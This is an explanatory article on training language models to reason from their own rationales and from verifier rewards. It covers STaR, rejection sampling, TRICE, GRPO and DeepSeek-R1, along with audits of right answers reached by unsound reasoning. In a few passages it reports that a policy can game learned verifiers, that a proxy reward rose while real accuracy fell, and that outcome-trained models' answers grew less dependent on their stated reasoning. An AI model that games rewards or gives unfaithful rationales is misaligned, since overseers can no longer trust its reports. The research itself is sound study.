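# Verifier-based feedback and self-generated rationales in training language models to reason

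## What separates a verifier's feedback from a model's own rationales?

Language models can be trained to reason using verifier-based feedback and self-generated rationales. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that it computes from the text so far. Given an arithmetic word problem, it can answer at once or first write out its steps, which are called a *rationale*. A *reasoning trace* is the record of a complete attempt, including both the rationale and the answer. A verifier is something that can accept or reject an attempt, such as an answer key or a program that checks proofs, and verifier-based feedback is its verdict.

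Writing out steps improves models' accuracy on many tasks. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes two usual ways to get a model to do this well, each with a drawback. People can write thousands of worked solutions for the model to imitate, which is expensive. Or they can put a few worked examples in the prompt, which costs almost nothing, but the model then generally performs much worse than one trained on a large set of answers. Alternatively, the model can write its own solutions and train on the good ones, though this works only as well as the method for selecting them.

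### Keeping samples and rewarding them

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a chosen set of texts to make those texts more probable under the model. The simplest way to use self-written traces is to sample many, discard those that fail some check, and fine-tune on the rest. Reinforcement learning, a more general method, assigns each response a number, the *reward*, and adjusts the model to make high-reward responses more likely. The model being trained, viewed as a distribution over possible responses, is called the *policy*. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), an automatic check supplies the reward, and training reinforces the sampled responses that pass.

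*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's book on this kind of training, calls a reward "verifiable" only if a program can check it, which excludes rewards from a learned model that approximates the judgment. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, uses "verifier" more loosely and includes trained graders. The looser sense, in which a verifier is anything that accepts or rejects a response, is more useful.

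Filtering and reinforcement learning are closer than they look. For a question *x* with correct answer *y*, let the model sample a rationale *r̂* and an answer *ŷ*, and pay a reward of 1 if *ŷ* equals *y* and 0 otherwise. To raise the average reward, the model's parameters should move in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}(\hat y = y)\,\nabla \log p(\hat r, \hat y \mid x)\right]$$

Each trace contributes the product of two factors to the average. The first is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the second is the change to the model that would make that trace more probable. Wrong traces therefore contribute nothing, just as if they had been deleted from a fine-tuning set. Zelikman and colleagues used this argument to present their filter as an approximation to reinforcement learning.

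*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the now common algorithm GRPO, points out that fine-tuning on samples filtered for correctness reinforces every correct response equally and never penalizes an incorrect one. GRPO does penalize incorrect responses, and it scored higher in the paper's comparison on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of penalties, because GRPO took its reward from a trained grader while the fine-tuning runs used a rule that checked the answer.

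### Who writes, who decides, and what the check covers

People who contrast "self-taught" with "verified" training tend to conflate three questions: who writes the trace, who or what decides whether training reinforces it, and whether that decision is based on the final answer, each step, or a whole proof.

Who writes the trace cannot be what separates a verifier's feedback from a model's own rationales. A model trained against a proof checker writes its own proofs, just as a self-taught model writes its own explanations. The model writes the trace in nearly all of these methods, though people can write it instead. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues fine-tuned one model on the human-written solutions in GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school word problems, and compared it with models that learned from their own output.

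The difference lies in what judges the model's reasoning, and it is smaller than the names suggest. In STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), an answer key determines which rationales are kept. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes STaR as a method that generates traces while the answer-checking reward stays fixed, and Uesato and colleagues classify it as "final-answer RL". So a model trained this way already learns from an external check, though a limited one. To make the signal fully internal, a developer would also have to drop the answer key, for instance by treating the model's most frequent answer as correct. Zelikman and colleagues suggested a version of this for questions that come without answers. Self-generated and verified training therefore differ by degree, and many methods use both.

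An *outcome reward* depends only on the final result, while a *process reward* is given for individual reasoning steps. Outcomes can be easy to check. Every GSM8K answer is an integer, for example, so comparing two strings is enough. Steps in ordinary prose are much harder to check. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) saw no simple way to automate the job, and their human labellers marked about 800,000 steps. Step labels show where the mistake in a wrong solution is, whereas an outcome label shows only that there is one. Formal proofs avoid this trade-off because software can check every line.

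### How far the signal stands from the model

The rewards closest to the model are those computed from its own output. Some are higher for responses in which the model was more confident, measured by the probabilities it assigned. The *majority-vote reward* uses several samples for the same question and gives credit to each response that matches the most frequent answer. Both approaches assume that confidence or agreement correlates with correctness.

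A trained grader is a model that has learned to predict whether a response, or a step in one, is correct. Its training labels often come from outside (in *DeepSeekMath* they came from checking answers by rule), but its judgment of a new response is still a prediction. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for scientific work, ranks learned verifiers below executable checks because a learned verifier is itself a model, and a policy can game it.

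An answer key holds a correct answer for each question, and a short program compares the response with it. The policy cannot alter the key. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the method simple but brittle, since a model may solve the problem and then format the answer in a way the program fails to match. A test suite runs a submitted program on chosen inputs and checks the results, so it can accept very different solutions. The kernel of a proof assistant such as Lean is a small trusted program that checks every step of a formally written proof. It needs the statement being proved but no reference solution.

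Answer keys, tests and proof kernels are equally independent of the policy, because all three are outside the model. They differ in how much of the response they check, from only the final answer with a key to the entire response with a kernel.

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) give the main argument for using rewards from outside the model. They say that rewards from a model's own probabilities cannot take it beyond what it already knows, whereas a compiler judges sophisticated programs as well as simple ones. The argument is plausible, but they describe their evidence that external rewards escape this limit as preliminary.

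Yang and colleagues treat a reward's cost, independence and validity as separate properties, and a more independent check is sometimes worse. The developers of the language model Step 3.5 Flash used rule-based checkers for code and logic but model-based verifiers for science and mathematics questions. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports that the model-based verifiers beat a standard rule-based answer checker on those questions by 2.0% on average over 450 training steps.

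### One question, eight answers

GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, compares each response with the other responses to the same question. Sample *G* responses, give response *i* the reward *rᵢ*, and compute its *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes a response with a positive advantage more likely and one with a negative advantage less likely. *DeepSeekMath* specifies that, under an outcome reward, every token in a response receives the same advantage. A wrong step in the middle of a successful response is therefore reinforced as much as the correct steps around it.

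Suppose a model answers one question eight times and produces 12, 12, 12, 15, 15, 15, 15 and 9. The correct answer is 12. Two of the 12s rest on valid steps, and the third gets there through mistakes that happen to cancel. Three different verifiers, each paying 1 or 0, lead to these advantages:

| Response | Majority vote | Answer key | Sound check of the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, valid steps (two responses) | −1 | +1.29 | +1.73 |
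| 12, flawed steps (one response) | −1 | +1.29 | −0.58 |
| 15 (four responses) | +1 | −0.77 | −0.58 |
| 9 (one response) | −1 | −0.77 | −0.58 |

With the answer key, three of the eight responses earn a reward, so the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation (dividing by eight) is about 0.484. Each response that answers 12 gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484, or about +1.29, and every other response gets −0.375/0.484, or about −0.77. If a share *p* of the group passes, each passing response gets √((1−*p*)/*p*) and each failing one gets −√(*p*/(1−*p*)), so the two valid solutions get a larger boost when only they pass. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), another textbook, notes that dividing by the standard deviation produces larger advantages for questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

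The eight traces are the same in every column. Training on the vote moves the model away from all of its correct solutions, while training on the answer key moves it towards them and also towards the bad derivation.

If all eight responses had been 15, every reward would have equaled the group's mean and every advantage would have been zero, so neither the vote nor the answer key would have updated the model. An outside check can only reinforce right answers that the model already sometimes produces.

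### Two levels of false positive

The vote accepts 15, which is wrong. This is an *answer-level false positive*: a wrong answer, program or proof that the verifier accepts. External checks can produce false positives too, especially test suites. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) observes that a correct program must pass the public tests, but a program that passes them may still be incorrect.

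The key's reward for the third 12 is a *reasoning-level false positive*, a right answer that is rewarded even though it was reached by unsound steps. *ContextRL* (2026), a paper on training models that read images, gives another example. A physics question shows pairs of magnets, and the model picks the correct option even though it wrongly concludes that the first pair attracts. The picture shows that pair with south pole facing south pole. A verifier that checks only the chosen option would reward that response. Uesato and colleagues were especially interested in these errors because traces with wrong answers are easy to filter out, while a bad trace with a right answer passes the filter.

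Researchers use "false positive" in two ways. Lightman and colleagues mean a right answer with incorrect reasoning, while others mean a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. Gupta and Joshi sensibly reconcile the two by defining an error relative to the reward the designer intended. By that definition, the key's acceptance of the third 12 is an error only if the designer wanted valid reasoning and not just a correct answer. The opposite error, a *false negative*, is a correct response that the verifier rejects. The vote makes this error on the valid 12s, and a string-matching program makes it when it rejects "0.5" because the reference answer is "1/2".

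### What "reliable" can mean

A signal might be reliable in the sense that its labels are correct, but even that takes some care to measure. Gupta and Joshi cite a majority-vote experiment in which only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start of training, yet 92% of the rewards were. When the majority was wrong, the other wrong answers rarely matched it, so they correctly received zero. In the eight-sample example, the wrong answers do agree with each other, and only one of the eight rewards is correct, the one for the 9.

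Or it might mean that training stays stable. He and colleagues found that a majority-vote reward matched ground-truth labels early in training. With further training, the reward kept rising while validation accuracy fell, so early results would have been a badly misleading guide to later performance.

Most papers report a third measure, held-out accuracy, which is accuracy on problems the model did not train on. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* takes the practical view that a reward can be imperfect as long as optimizing it improves the real task. By that standard, a signal with a fair number of wrong labels could still count as reliable.

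Sounder reasoning is a further demand, and good accuracy does not guarantee it. When Uesato and colleagues trained a model on its own traces, filtered by final answer, it got 23.5% of GSM8K test problems wrong, against 22.3% for the model that learned from human-written solutions. Among the problems each model answered correctly, however, 19.8% of the first model's traces contained a faulty step, compared with 11.4% for the second. (The raters disagreed a good deal, so the size of that gap is uncertain.)

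Valid steps may also have little to do with how the model got its answer. A rationale is *faithful* if it reflects what actually produced the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested one aspect of faithfulness in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* by cutting rationales short and checking whether the answer changed. They applied RLVR to a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 reasoning tasks. Accuracy generally improved, but on 19 of the tasks the model's answers became less dependent on its written reasoning.

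## How does a model teach itself from its own rationales?

STaR starts with a pretrained model, a large set of questions with answers but no worked solutions, and about ten worked examples. The model writes the rest of the training data itself. Zelikman and colleagues run the method as a loop:

1. Put the worked examples in front of each question, so that the model copies their format and writes a rationale before its answer. The model decodes greedily, meaning that it always takes the most probable next token, so each question gets one attempt.
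2. Compare the answer with the key, and keep the trace if they match.
3. For each question the model got wrong, ask again with the correct answer marked in the prompt. If the new rationale ends in that answer, keep it too, but delete the hint from the stored prompt.
4. Fine-tune the original model on all the traces kept so far in this round.
5. Have the fine-tuned model attempt the questions again, and repeat until accuracy stops rising.

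In step 3, *rationalization*, the model gets the correct answer to a question it failed and generates a rationale for it. For example, one prompt includes the question of where you put your grapes just before checking out, with "(CORRECT)" beside the option "grocery cart". The model then trains on the rationale as though it had found the answer without the hint. Without this step, failed questions add no training data, so the loop stalls once the model stops solving new questions.

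Showing the answer also weakens the check, because the model only has to repeat the answer in step 3, whereas it had to reach it in step 2. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) describe an extreme case in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*. They trained a helper to write rationales with the answer in view, and it learned to write almost what the unaided model would have written and then paste in the correct answer. In one run, its probabilities differed from the unaided model's by 0.61 nats (a unit of information) over the whole rationale and by 42.5 nats over the final answer.

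### Why filtering approximates a policy gradient

The gradient formula given earlier for filtered traces takes only a few lines to derive. With the same 0-or-1 reward, the expected reward for a question *x* with answer *y* is

$$J = \sum_{\hat r,\hat y} p(\hat r,\hat y \mid x)\,\mathbf{1}(\hat y = y)$$

which is just the probability that the model answers correctly. Only *p* depends on the model's parameters, and ∇*p* = *p* ∇log *p*, so

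$$\nabla J = \sum_{\hat r,\hat y} p(\hat r,\hat y \mid x)\,\mathbf{1}(\hat y = y)\,\nabla \log p(\hat r,\hat y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}(\hat y = y)\,\nabla \log p(\hat r,\hat y \mid x)\right]$$

This average excludes wrong traces, so the model learns nothing from a solution with nine correct steps and an error in the tenth.

Subtracting a constant from every reward, so that wrong answers score below zero, would leave this average unchanged because the probabilities of all possible responses sum to one. But it would change the update from a small batch of samples. If every answer in the batch were wrong, the update would make those responses less likely, whereas STaR's filter discards them.

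STaR departs from the exact gradient in two ways. It generates one greedy response per question instead of sampling randomly, which reduces noise but biases the choice of rationales. It also takes many training steps on the same traces before generating new ones.

### Results with GPT-J

Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. CommonsenseQA is a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, each with five options. The scores are for its development set, which was kept out of training.

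| Accuracy of GPT-J | Fine-tuned on answers alone | STaR without rationalization | STaR with rationalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (development set) | 60.0% | 68.8% | 72.5% |
| GSM8K (test set) | 5.8% | 10.1% | 10.7% |

GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger than the model trained with STaR, scored 73.0% on CommonsenseQA after fine-tuning on answers alone. When adding numbers with up to five digits, the STaR model reached 89.5% accuracy after 16 rounds, compared with 76.3% for a model trained without rationales.

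The filter doesn't fully explain the CommonsenseQA result. These scores come from runs that kept the worked examples in the prompt during fine-tuning. In runs that omitted them, STaR scored 60.9% without rationalization, barely better than training on answers alone, and 69.9% with it.

Rationalization helped more on some tasks than on others. It raised accuracy on two-digit addition from under 1% to 32% in a single round. Without it, the model generally had to master sums of one length before it made progress on the next. On GSM8K, accuracy was 0.6 points higher with rationalization, or about eight of the 1,319 test questions, but that run also had ten extra rounds.

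Zelikman and colleagues also had 20 crowdworkers rank rationales for questions that the model got right both before and after training. The workers were 30% more likely to rank the STaR rationale above the one from before training. They were also 74% more likely to prefer it to a human-written rationale, which the researchers attributed to the difficulty of getting good rationales from people.

### Why more sampling backfired

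*Temperature* controls how random a model's sampling is, and greedy decoding uses a temperature of zero. One alternative to rationalization is to raise the temperature and try each failed question several times. Zelikman and colleagues tried temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7, and the resulting models were consistently worse than those trained without rationalization. Random sampling produced many more right answers from wrong reasoning, and training on that reasoning hurt generalization. Where the written steps have a fixed format, they also gradually became meaningless, and the model stopped improving.

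A model that guesses at random among five options has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, chance of picking the right one at least once in ten tries. With two options, the chance is 99.9%. Filtering by an answer key would then let nearly every question into the training set, whether or not the model could solve it.

Zelikman and colleagues note the same problem as a limit of STaR. They found that tasks where guessing often succeeds, such as yes-or-no questions, yield many poor rationales, and they left open how to filter these out. STaR also needs a starting model that already does better than chance. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not begin learning this way even on addition.

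Yet most later methods work with a sampling temperature of 0.7 or higher. Phan and colleagues sampled at 1 and did see right answers with wrong reasons, but their models still improved on most tasks. They suggest that their base model, PaLM 2, was strong enough to write good rationales from the start. They did not test this separately, but it seems plausible, and it would mean that the temperature finding reflects the weakness of the models more than the effect of sampling.

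### More samples and no hints

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, or RFT, reduces the loop to one round. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA models on the human solutions in GSM8K, then sampled 100 reasoning traces per question at a temperature of 0.7. They dropped traces with wrong answers or with calculations that failed when run in Python, which is a partial check on the steps. They kept one of the remaining traces for each distinct list of equations.

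Accuracy rose from 35.9% to 41.7% for the 7-billion-parameter model but barely changed for the 33-billion-parameter one (54.6% before, 54.5% after). The larger model produced more correct traces per question (about 89, compared with 53), but these contained fewer distinct solutions (2.8 on average, compared with 5.3). Pooling traces from several models raised the smaller model's accuracy to 49.3%. The number of distinct correct solutions therefore seems to matter more than the total number of correct traces.

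Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, returned to several rounds with a method they call ReST-EM. Like STaR, it fine-tunes the original model each time. It draws 32 solutions per problem on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 64 on the programming set APPS, and keeps at most ten correct ones. The "EM" stands for expectation-maximization, a standard procedure that alternates between two steps. With a reward of 0 or 1, the first step restricts the model's current distribution to correct responses:

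$$q(\hat r,\hat y \mid x) \propto \mathbf{1}(\hat y = y)\,p_{\text{old}}(\hat r,\hat y \mid x)$$

The second step fits a new model to *q*. Sampling and filtering approximate the first step, and fine-tuning carries out the second.

ReST-EM does not use rationalization. In preliminary experiments, Singh and colleagues found that rationalization substantially increased the number of right answers with incorrect reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues found nearly the opposite, that hints helped and random sampling was harmful. Singh and colleagues gave no figures for their trials, so it is hard to know how much of the disagreement is due to differences between the models.

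Their other comparisons are better supported. On about 5,000 MATH questions with one solution each, training on the model's own solutions beat training on human-written ones. Three rounds reached 41.9% on MATH, while a single round with three times as many samples reached 40.3%. But more rounds don't always help. Accuracy on training problems kept rising, but on APPS, which has about a third as many problems, test accuracy fell in the second round.

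### TRICE and the hard questions

TRICE, the method that Phan and colleagues proposed, treats the rationale as a *latent variable*: something that connects the question to the answer but is missing from the data. The probability of the right answer is a sum over every rationale *z* that the model might write:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\,p(y \mid z, x)$$

STaR approximately maximizes this probability, and TRICE maximizes its logarithm. Because ∇*p* = *p* ∇log *p*, the gradient of STaR's objective for a question is *p*(*y* | *x*) times the gradient of TRICE's. If the model solves a question 1% of the time, STaR's objective gives it a hundredth of the weight that TRICE's does. Phan and colleagues argue that STaR can therefore stop learning from hard questions. Greedy decoding makes this worse, because if the model's single attempt at a question fails, the question gets no weight unless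 rationalization produces the correct answer.

TRICE stores one rationale per question. At each step, it samples a new rationale and replaces the stored one if the new one reaches the right answer. Otherwise, training reuses the stored rationale, so a hard question keeps contributing after the model has solved it once.

A failed attempt can also contribute to the update. TRICE subtracts from each update *β* times the gradient for the newly drawn rationale, where *β* estimates the model's current accuracy. If the new rationale is correct, it has a weight of 1 − *β*. If it is incorrect, the update moves the model towards the stored rationale and, with weight *β*, away from the incorrect one. At 90% accuracy, failures are rare and informative, and they have a weight of 0.9, while new successes have a weight of 0.1. The subtraction leaves the average update unchanged, for the same reason as the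 constant discussed above, but makes each update less noisy.

Phan and colleagues compared the methods on PaLM 2, training only a set of prompt vectors, not the model's weights. BIG-Bench Hard consists of 27 varied reasoning tasks.

| Accuracy with greedy decoding | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| STaR | 62.0% | 53.5% |
| Rejection sampling | 64.6% | 77.9% |
| TRICE, correct rationales only | 67.8% | 72.8% |
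| TRICE, learning from failures too | 72.8% | 74.7% |

STaR never found a valid rationale for about a fifth of the GSM8K training questions, while TRICE missed about 1%. Learning from failures accounted for roughly half of TRICE's advantage over STaR on BIG-Bench Hard, but only 1.9 of the 21.2 points on GSM8K. Rejection sampling, which draws several rationales from the current model and trains on the correct ones, beat TRICE on GSM8K. Much of STaR's deficit on GSM8K probably came from training too long on the same rationales without refreshing them. Phan and colleagues observed that the model memorized these rationales and reproduced them in the next round.

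V-STaR, another descendant, uses the failures to train a separate grader.

### Quiet-STaR and ordinary text

All of these methods need questions with checkable answers. *Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024) removes that requirement by using ordinary web text as the check. The model writes a short hidden rationale, or "thought", after every token of a document and then predicts the tokens that follow. A small added network sets how much the thought influences each prediction, which matters early in training, when the thoughts are mostly noise.

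The model writes several thoughts at each position. Thought *j* earns

$$r_j = \log p(\text{next tokens} \mid \text{thought } j) - \log \bar p(\text{next tokens})$$

where *p̄* is the average over the thoughts at that position. A thought gets a positive reward if it makes the real continuation more probable than the others do. The training code then drops the negative rewards because training was more stable without them, so Quiet-STaR, like STaR, reinforces successes and ignores failures.

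Training with Quiet-STaR on web text alone raised Mistral 7B's accuracy when answering directly from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA. The model made these gains without training on either task, though its scores remain low. Writing a thought after every token also takes a lot of computation. To reduce this, *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) trains the model in stages and finally uses reinforcement learning to return it to ordinary next-token prediction.

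Quiet-STaR's reward is external in the sense that the model cannot alter the text it has to predict. But predicting a document well is a different goal from reasoning correctly, and the document itself may be wrong.

### From filtered batches to online reinforcement learning

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes STaR as one of the precursors to RLVR. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) applied RLVR at a much larger scale. Its first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, started from a pretrained base model with no fine-tuning on worked solutions. The reward came from rules that checked the answer and the format. Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

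R1-Zero differs from STaR in three ways. First, it trained on fresh samples. It generated 8,192 responses at a time, split them into 16 batches, and used each batch for one update. STaR trained on a fixed set of traces in each round, for 40 steps in the first round and usually 20% more in each later one. Second, R1-Zero kept updating the same model, while STaR restarted from the original model each round. Third, GRPO penalized failed responses, which STaR left out of training.

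GRPO also changes how much hard questions contribute to training. If the model solves a question with probability *p*, each method's average update can be written as a weight times ∇log *p*. The weight is *p* for the plain policy gradient and 1 for TRICE. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives a weight of √(*p*/(1−*p*)) for large groups, ignoring its limits on how far the policy can move. At *p* = 1%, the three weights are 0.01, 1 and about 0.1. GRPO therefore underweights hard questions less than the plain gradient does, but it still needs a correct answer to learn from. With R1-Zero's 16 samples per question, about 85% of groups at *p* = 1% would contain none and provide no learning signal. Rationalization addressed this case, but R1-Zero had no equivalent.

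R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed languages, so the developers built DeepSeek-R1 in several stages, two of which filtered traces by whether the answer was correct, as STaR does. To prepare the first fine-tuning set, they sampled several R1-Zero traces for each of several thousand prompts, kept the readable ones with correct answers, and had another model clean them up. After a stage of reinforcement learning, they again sampled several responses per prompt and kept only the correct ones, which gave them about 600,000 reasoning traces for fine-tuning. This second filter was not purely rule-based, because for some traces a language model compared the answer with the reference.

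### What 2025 and 2026 work still uses

The plain loop is now used mostly as a baseline, and not a very strong one. In *EpiCaR*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) ran three rounds of STaR on six Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models. STaR raised accuracy on MATH by more than 0.2 points on only two, the Qwen-3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

Yeom and colleagues argue that training only on successes makes models overconfident, but their results are mixed. The average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.093 to 0.273 on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen-3, shrank slightly on the 8-billion one, and hardly changed on the Llama models. Their method trains the model on its correct traces but also uses the incorrect ones that would otherwise be discarded, by teaching the model to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether each trace, right or wrong, is correct. On the larger Qwen-3, accuracy was about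 the same as with STaR (49.8% against 49.5%), and the model was noticeably better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

*See, Think, Learn* (2025) adapts the loop to models that answer questions about images. It criticizes rationalization for producing rationales that look correct but keep the flawed reasoning. Lean-STaR applies the loop to formal proofs, and another variant allows only intermediate steps that a formal system certifies.

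Rationalization has returned because RLVR has the same trouble with questions that the model never solves. In *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026), the model sees part of a reference solution along with its failed response and score, then writes a standalone solution that mentions neither the response nor the feedback, much as STaR deleted its hint.

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, drop the filter and use one model as both student and teacher. The student is given only the question and generates an attempt. The teacher, a frozen copy with the reference solution in its prompt, assigns probabilities to the next token at every position in the attempt. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, so even a failed attempt provides a signal at every token. Across three competition benchmarks, the average score of the smallest Qwen3 model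 they tested rose from 37.1% to 43.4% at its best checkpoint, compared with 37.7% for GRPO. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the two methods scored nearly the same, with 64.8% for self-distillation and 64.0% for GRPO.

This method is appealing because a model shown the solution might find the error in its own attempt. Two audits from late 2026 cast serious doubt on that. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) gave an 8-billion-parameter teacher the solutions to problems it had failed 12 times in a row, and its accuracy on them rose from 0% to 58.6%. But when they asked teachers of three sizes to judge partial solutions containing an error, the teachers caught only 13% to 26% of the errors, even when given the correct solution. Students whose teachers were given only the problem often did as well as students whose teachers also had the solution,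 or better. At 4 billion parameters, the students of problem-only teachers scored 15 points higher when tested with the model's extended "thinking" mode off.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge*, trained students to move *away* from the teacher. With thinking mode off, the 8-billion-parameter model's AIME score rose from about 26% to 73.8%, and its responses became nearly four times as long. When the teacher saw the solution to an unrelated problem, the score still reached 71.5%. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the same model had scored 75.8% before this training with thinking mode on. The sampling settings differed, but the training seems mainly to have restored the student's existing ability to write at length.

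## How often does a right answer come from wrong reasoning?

A filter that checks only the final answer keeps every rationale that reaches it, sound or not. Suppose that a share *s* of a model's rationales are sound and always lead to the right answer, while the unsound ones still hit it with probability *g*. The share of accepted rationales that are sound is then

$$\frac{s}{s+(1-s)\,g}$$

If a model reasons soundly 30% of the time, only 46% of its accepted rationales are sound on true-or-false questions, where *g*, the chance that unsound reasoning reaches the right answer, is 0.5. The share of sound rationales rises to 68% with five options. If the answer is an integer from 0 to 999 and the model guesses blindly, *g* is 0.001 and the share is 99.8%.

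A smaller share of right answers comes from sound reasoning when the questions are hard. If the model reasons soundly only 1% of the time and otherwise guesses at random, that share falls to about 5% with five options and 91% with a thousand possible answers. So the traces that reach right answers are least trustworthy on the questions the model could learn the most from.

Even on multiple-choice questions, *g* can be higher than chance. According to Zelikman and colleagues, simple heuristics can get about 30% on CommonsenseQA without any reasoning, for example by picking the option closest in meaning to the question. A *g* of 30% would lower the 68% to 59%. But in their addition task, wrong working almost always produced a wrong sum.

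### Ways to be right without a sound argument

The appendix to the STaR paper lists flawed CommonsenseQA rationales that all end in the right answer. One question asks what someone might get from learning about science. The model's rationale was that the answer must be something people get from learning about science, that learning about science would increase knowledge, and that the answer was therefore "increased knowledge". None of this is false, but it only restates the question. Another question asks where a small dog is likely to be barking after a squirrel has run up to its home. The rationale was that squirrels are not small dogs, so the answer was "tree". In a run that included hints in training, the model generated a rationale for an airport and then answered "train station", which was the hinted option.

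The formula treats unsound reasoning as a guess with a fixed chance of success. On harder problems the flaws are more varied, and many of them barely threaten the answer. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on outcome rewards and had four annotators examine its correct but flawed solutions to competition-style problems. They sorted the flaws into six types:

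| Flaw | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked precondition | 34 | Dividing by *x* without checking that *x* is not zero |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 |
| Overgeneralization | 21 | Testing *n* = 1, 2 and 3, then asserting the rule for every *n* |
| Miracle step | 21 | Confused working, then the right value with no derivation |
| Unverified assumption | 18 | Assuming a triangle is equilateral when the largest one happens to be |
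| Irrelevant error | 15 | Finding *x* = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for \|*x*\| |

In 73 of the 131 cases (the unchecked preconditions, overgeneralizations and unverified assumptions), the model relied on something true and failed only to justify it. Such a mistake can leave the answer right nearly every time.

One solution reached the right answer despite several flaws. The task was to find all pairs of functions that satisfy an equation for every positive integer *n*. The model tried two simple pairs, which failed at *n* = 1. It then gave the correct pair without explaining where it came from, checked it only at *n* = 1, and, after a further miscalculation, declared it the only solution.

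A model may also know the answer already. Mang and colleagues made the same model answer without any steps and listed its 64 most probable answers. The list included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. On AIME, where answers run from 0 to 999, 64 random guesses would include the correct one about 6% of the time. The list included the correct answer for 83% of problems where the model had used a miracle step, compared with 63% for the other flaws. The researchers suspect that the model memorized answers during pretraining. They infer this mostly by ruling out other explanations, but memorization fits the pattern well, and it means that a large answer space gives less protection than the formula implies.

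### What auditors found

Three audits of correct answers found very different rates of wrong reasoning. *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had mathematics graduate students judge solutions to competition problems. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) used language models as judges on easier benchmarks. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on logic puzzles with an outcome reward alone, then checked its reasoning with a theorem prover.

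| Audit | Who wrote the traces | Judge | When a trace passes | Right answers that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B | Graduate students | Every step follows | 49.6% |
| Advani | Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters | Three language models | Average step score is at least 0.8 | 31% to 50% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, after training on the puzzles | Theorem prover | Earlier assertions entail the answer | 89.4% |

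Guo and colleagues used 146 problems that ask for an answer, and the models got 117 right. Annotators with experience of mathematical competitions, working from reference solutions, accepted the reasoning in 58 of the 117. Each label went through three rounds of review by different people. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the models got 13 of 31 answers right, and none of the 13 had sound reasoning.

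Of the 88 solutions with flawed reasoning, 59 had the right answer, so *g* was about 67%. Even on the IMO problems it was 42%. Blind guessing would almost never work on these problems, so the models clearly weren't guessing. Most likely they often found the answer by a partly legitimate route, such as spotting a pattern in small cases, and then failed to prove it. The annotators counted any logical gap as a failure, which is right for a proof but severe for a question that only requires a number.

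(Guo and colleagues also write that 57.7% of sampled traces from OpenMathReasoning, a public training set, contain flaws. In their own table, 57.7% is the share of right answers on those problems that had *sound* reasoning, so the claim may be a slip.)

The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) cites similar evidence from a separate benchmark, ProcessBench, in which invalid traces with correct answers reached 51.8% on olympiad-level math problems.

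Advani's figures are more doubtful. The study covers 10,734 reasoning traces from Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B on grade-school arithmetic, science questions and questions that require combining facts from several documents. Three language models scored each step as 1 (correct), 0.5 (partly flawed) or 0 (wrong), and the study counted a trace as flawed if its average score was below 0.8. By this measure, between 50% and 69% of correct answers had flawed reasoning.

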